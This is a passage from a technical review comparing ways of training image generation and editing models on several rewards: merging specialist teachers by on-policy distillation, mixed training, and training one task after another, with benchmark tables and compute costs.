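| Mixed, GRPO-Guard | 0.89 | 0.94 | 23.12 | 0.307 | 0.763 |
| Mixed, DiffusionNFT | 0.95 | 0.96 | 22.59 | 0.282 | 0.715 |
| One reward after another | 0.94 | 0.91 | 23.80 | 0.331 | 0.851 |
| DiffusionOPD | 0.96 | 0.94 | 23.99 | 0.342 | 0.929 |

The merged student nearly matched each teacher on that teacher's speciality, which is impressive given how badly each teacher did on everything else. But mixed training with DiffusionNFT was almost as good as the merged student on GenEval and slightly better on text. It fell behind on aesthetics, and six of the eight measures in the average are predictors of preference, quality or match to the prompt.

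That shortfall may come from too little training as well as from conflict. The aesthetic teacher trained for 85.75 hours, while the mixed runs took about 129 hours for all three tasks, so an equal split would have given aesthetics about 43 hours. Li and colleagues also chose the better algorithm for each teacher, whereas each mixed run used one algorithm for all tasks. They found that GRPO-Guard reached higher aesthetic scores than DiffusionNFT, which fits the pattern in the table.

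Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-OPD*, first added rewards to ordinary GRPO one at a time. Trained with the GenEval reward alone, the model scored 0.94 on GenEval. Adding text rendering lowered this score to 0.89, adding PickScore lowered it to 0.82, and adding DeQA, an image-quality score, lowered it to 0.73.

Fang and colleagues' merged model averaged 0.902 over four measures, compared with 0.817 for mixed GRPO. Before distillation, they initialized the student by averaging the teachers' parameters. Mixed GRPO from the same start averaged 0.844, so this warm start explains about a third of the gap. The mixed baseline may also be weaker than it should be. They describe it as trained on three rewards, but its GenEval and text scores are those of the four-reward run, and the three-reward run did better on both.

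Flow-OPD also brings back some of the competition that separate teachers were meant to avoid. A prompt for a poster goes to the text teacher, which has no particular reason to make the poster beautiful. The team therefore added an aesthetic teacher that supervises every prompt, with weight $\lambda$. At any one state, the direction with the lowest total loss is then

$$\frac{v_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,v_{\text{aesthetic}}}{1+\lambda}$$

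if both terms use the same step weights. This is a weighted compromise between two teachers instead of two rewards. It seems to have been worthwhile, since the student's HPS score was 0.330 with the aesthetic teacher and 0.300 without it.

*StepX-OPD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) evaluated DiffusionOPD and Flow-OPD under one protocol. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, DiffusionOPD averaged 0.902 and Flow-OPD 0.879, compared with 0.711 for the original model. On FLUX.1-dev, they averaged 0.894 and 0.886, compared with 0.737 for the original, so merging works on more than one generator.

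But the merged models also tended to write words from the prompt into pictures when nobody had asked for text. On one set of prompts, this happened in 21 pictures from the original Stable Diffusion model and 218 from DiffusionOPD. The reward for rendering text is a likely cause, and mixed training on that reward might have the same effect.

### Does merging help with generation and editing?

*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation in Diffusion Models* (Chow, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the numerical comparison missing from the Qwen report, though on the smaller Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. It compares training one model on generation and editing rewards together with merging separate teachers trained on the same kinds of reward.

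With UnifiedReward as the reward, mixed training raised scores by 5.5% on general generation, 6.6% on general editing, and 93.3% on a separate editing test, where the starting score was very low. A student merged with DiffusionOPD on the same amount of data scored 2.6% higher than the mixed model on general editing, but the mixed model kept a broader range of abilities. With a second pair of rewards, mixed training raised the general editing score by 7.3% and left the general generation score unchanged.

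The text-to-image teachers in these tests scored 0.66 and 0.49 on general generation, below the original model's 0.73, because training on one reward had damaged their other abilities. Using such weak teachers put merging at a disadvantage, but training tasks apart risks producing narrow teachers like these.

Merging did better than mixed training in a test with three rewards, all for generation. The merged student scored 8.2% higher than the mixed model on general quality, though still 9.6% below the original. The results do not consistently favour one method, and they give little support to the idea that mixed training on generation and editing must end in a bad compromise.

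In *DanceOPD*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report a larger advantage for merging. Their method compares student and teacher at only one late state per picture, because states from the same picture are closely related. One experiment combined a teacher for local edits, such as adding or removing an object, with a teacher for global edits, such as changing the style. The first four columns are GEdit scores.

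| Model | Adding objects | Removing objects | Changing background | Editing overall | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local-edit teacher | 5.56 | 6.02 | 4.86 | 5.10 | 0.793 |
| Global-edit teacher | 3.12 | 1.43 | 4.04 | 3.75 | 0.808 |
| Joint training | 4.63 | 5.09 | 4.13 | 4.55 | 0.821 |
| Averaged parameters | 4.43 | 4.23 | 4.38 | 4.72 | 0.811 |
| DanceOPD | 5.18 | 4.35 | 6.15 | 5.50 | 0.848 |

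DanceOPD had the best overall scores and did better than either teacher on backgrounds. But it scored more than a quarter lower than the local teacher at removing objects, and also lower than joint training. The joint baseline appears to have learned from mixed example data, so these results don't compare DanceOPD with mixed reinforcement learning.

The same team found that gradient conflict can return during merging. When they combined batches from three tasks in each update instead of alternating between tasks, the average editing score fell by 4.6%. Adding objects got 17.5% worse and removing them 13.5% worse, while style and colour changes improved. DiffusionOPD, however, combines all tasks in each update to keep the updates steady and avoid favouring one task.

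### Training one task after the other

A developer can also avoid mixing tasks by training a single model on one task at a time. *Skywork UniPic 2.0* trained a 2-billion-parameter model with GRPO, first on editing and then on generation.

| Reinforcement learning | GenEval | DPG-Bench | GEdit | ImgEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 83.68 | 6.31 | 3.95 |
| Editing only | 0.83 | 83.99 | 6.59 | 4.00 |
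| Generation only | 0.87 | 83.97 | 6.40 | 3.95 |
| Editing, then generation | 0.89 | 84.36 | 6.59 | 4.00 |

The second stage, which trained generation, did not undo the gains in editing. With GPT-4.1 as the editing judge, the editing scores fell only from 6.55 to 6.54 on GEdit and from 4.04 to 3.99 on ImgEdit.

The evidence that the tasks *help* each other is weaker. Training on generation alone raised GEdit by 0.09, and training on editing first added 0.02 to the final GenEval score. The two-stage model had more reinforcement learning in total, which may explain the second gain. No run used the opposite order or trained on both tasks at once, so the results can't show that the order matters or that mixing would have failed. In UniGen-1.5, mixing generation and editing did almost no harm.

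Training on the tasks one after another needs no teachers or merging stage, but later tasks can erase what the model learned from earlier ones. The sequential baseline in the DiffusionOPD comparison, which has the same scores as the one in MARBLE, needed a hand-made schedule to limit this forgetting. It still did better on average than either mixed run.

### The same method in language models

Several language-model developers adopted this method in 2026. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes merging an expert in reasoning and agentic tasks with an expert in helpfulness, safety and conversation, which lets the developers train and evaluate each expert independently. *Motif 3* (2026) describes merging seven specialists. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve, with the stated aim of not sacrificing the best performance in one domain for that in another.

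The student writes an answer, and the teacher for that kind of request supplies its probabilities for each next word. *Motif 3* switches off the original rewards during merging. *Solar Open 2* calls adding those rewards back largely redundant, since each teacher's probabilities already reflect its reward. DPO relies on the same link between a reward and its best policy.

The specialists seem to need merging, since each of the five image-and-text models in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) leads in its own domain but trails in the others. The popularity of training separately and then merging shows that it is practical at large scale, but is only indirect evidence that it beats a well-tuned run that mixes the tasks.

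### What merging costs

DiffusionOPD reports a training time of about 97 hours, which counts only the slowest teacher and the merging stage. That figure suits a developer who can train all the teachers at once. Counting all three teachers raises the total to about 177 hours, compared with 128 to 148 for the mixed and sequential baselines. If every run used the same hardware, training the teachers separately and merging them took 19% to 38% more computation than the baselines.

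The merging stage takes little compute by comparison. Chow and colleagues found that the first denoising steps largely settle what an edit will change, so their method, PrefixOPD, stops the student's editing runs early and compares directions in those steps. This cut the merging stage from 15.5 to 8.6 GPU-hours and improved the results.

Memory is manageable because each request needs only one teacher. The Qwen-Image team keeps the active teacher on the GPU and the other in ordinary memory. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* describes the same arrangement for twelve teachers of 250 billion parameters each. At two bytes per parameter, storing them would take about 6 TB, but the computation per batch would not grow with the number of teachers.

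Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use no teachers in *Self-OPD*. At each step, their student tries several random continuations, finishes each picture and compares the rewards to guide that step. The researchers report better results than earlier reinforcement learning and distillation methods. But the method adds up the normalised rewards, so the developer again has to decide how much each one counts.

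A student also depends on the quality of its teachers. It can do slightly better than they do: Flow-OPD's student scored 0.93 on text rendering and its text teacher 0.92. Developers can also aim past the teacher by exaggerating what it learned. If $u$ is the teacher's direction and $b$ is that of a reference model, such as the student's starting point, the new target is

$$\tilde u=u+\alpha\,(u-b)$$

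With $\alpha=1$, Chow and colleagues raised DanceOPD's average editing score by 12.4%. The formula exaggerates the teacher's mistakes as well as its skills.

The highest-scoring teacher does not always produce the best student. In one experiment by Chow and colleagues on editing text in pictures, a teacher trained by reinforcement learning scored 28.2% higher than a supervised one, but its student scored 9.1% lower on the same task. The stronger teacher had become worse at other edits. Chow and colleagues recommend choosing a teacher that beats the student's starting point on the teacher's own task and has kept its other abilities. For language models, *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) also checks how far teacher and student agree on the most likely next words, because a student learns less easily from a teacher that favours very different words.

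Merging still needs a task label to choose the teacher. Wang and colleagues tested this with a student that makes pictures in four steps. Text rendering scored 0.90 with the right teacher for each batch, 0.74 with a random teacher and 0.67 with the average of all three. Random and averaged teachers have much the same effect because predicting the average target minimizes the expected squared error when targets are chosen at random.

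Such an average would produce a bad picture for fills and removals. In a flow model, the predicted final image is $x_t-t\,v$, so averaging two directions averages the two predicted images. If one teacher predicts a vase and the other a bare wall, the student's target is a half-transparent vase. *DreOPD* (2026) warns more generally that a shared student tends to settle between its teachers.

The label is easy to supply when the training data are already sorted by task, as fills and removals are in OneReward. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that choosing one teacher in advance works less well when the task is unclear or a request needs several abilities. For example, "Remove the lamp and put a vase on the table" needs both teachers, but a single label would send the whole request to one of them.
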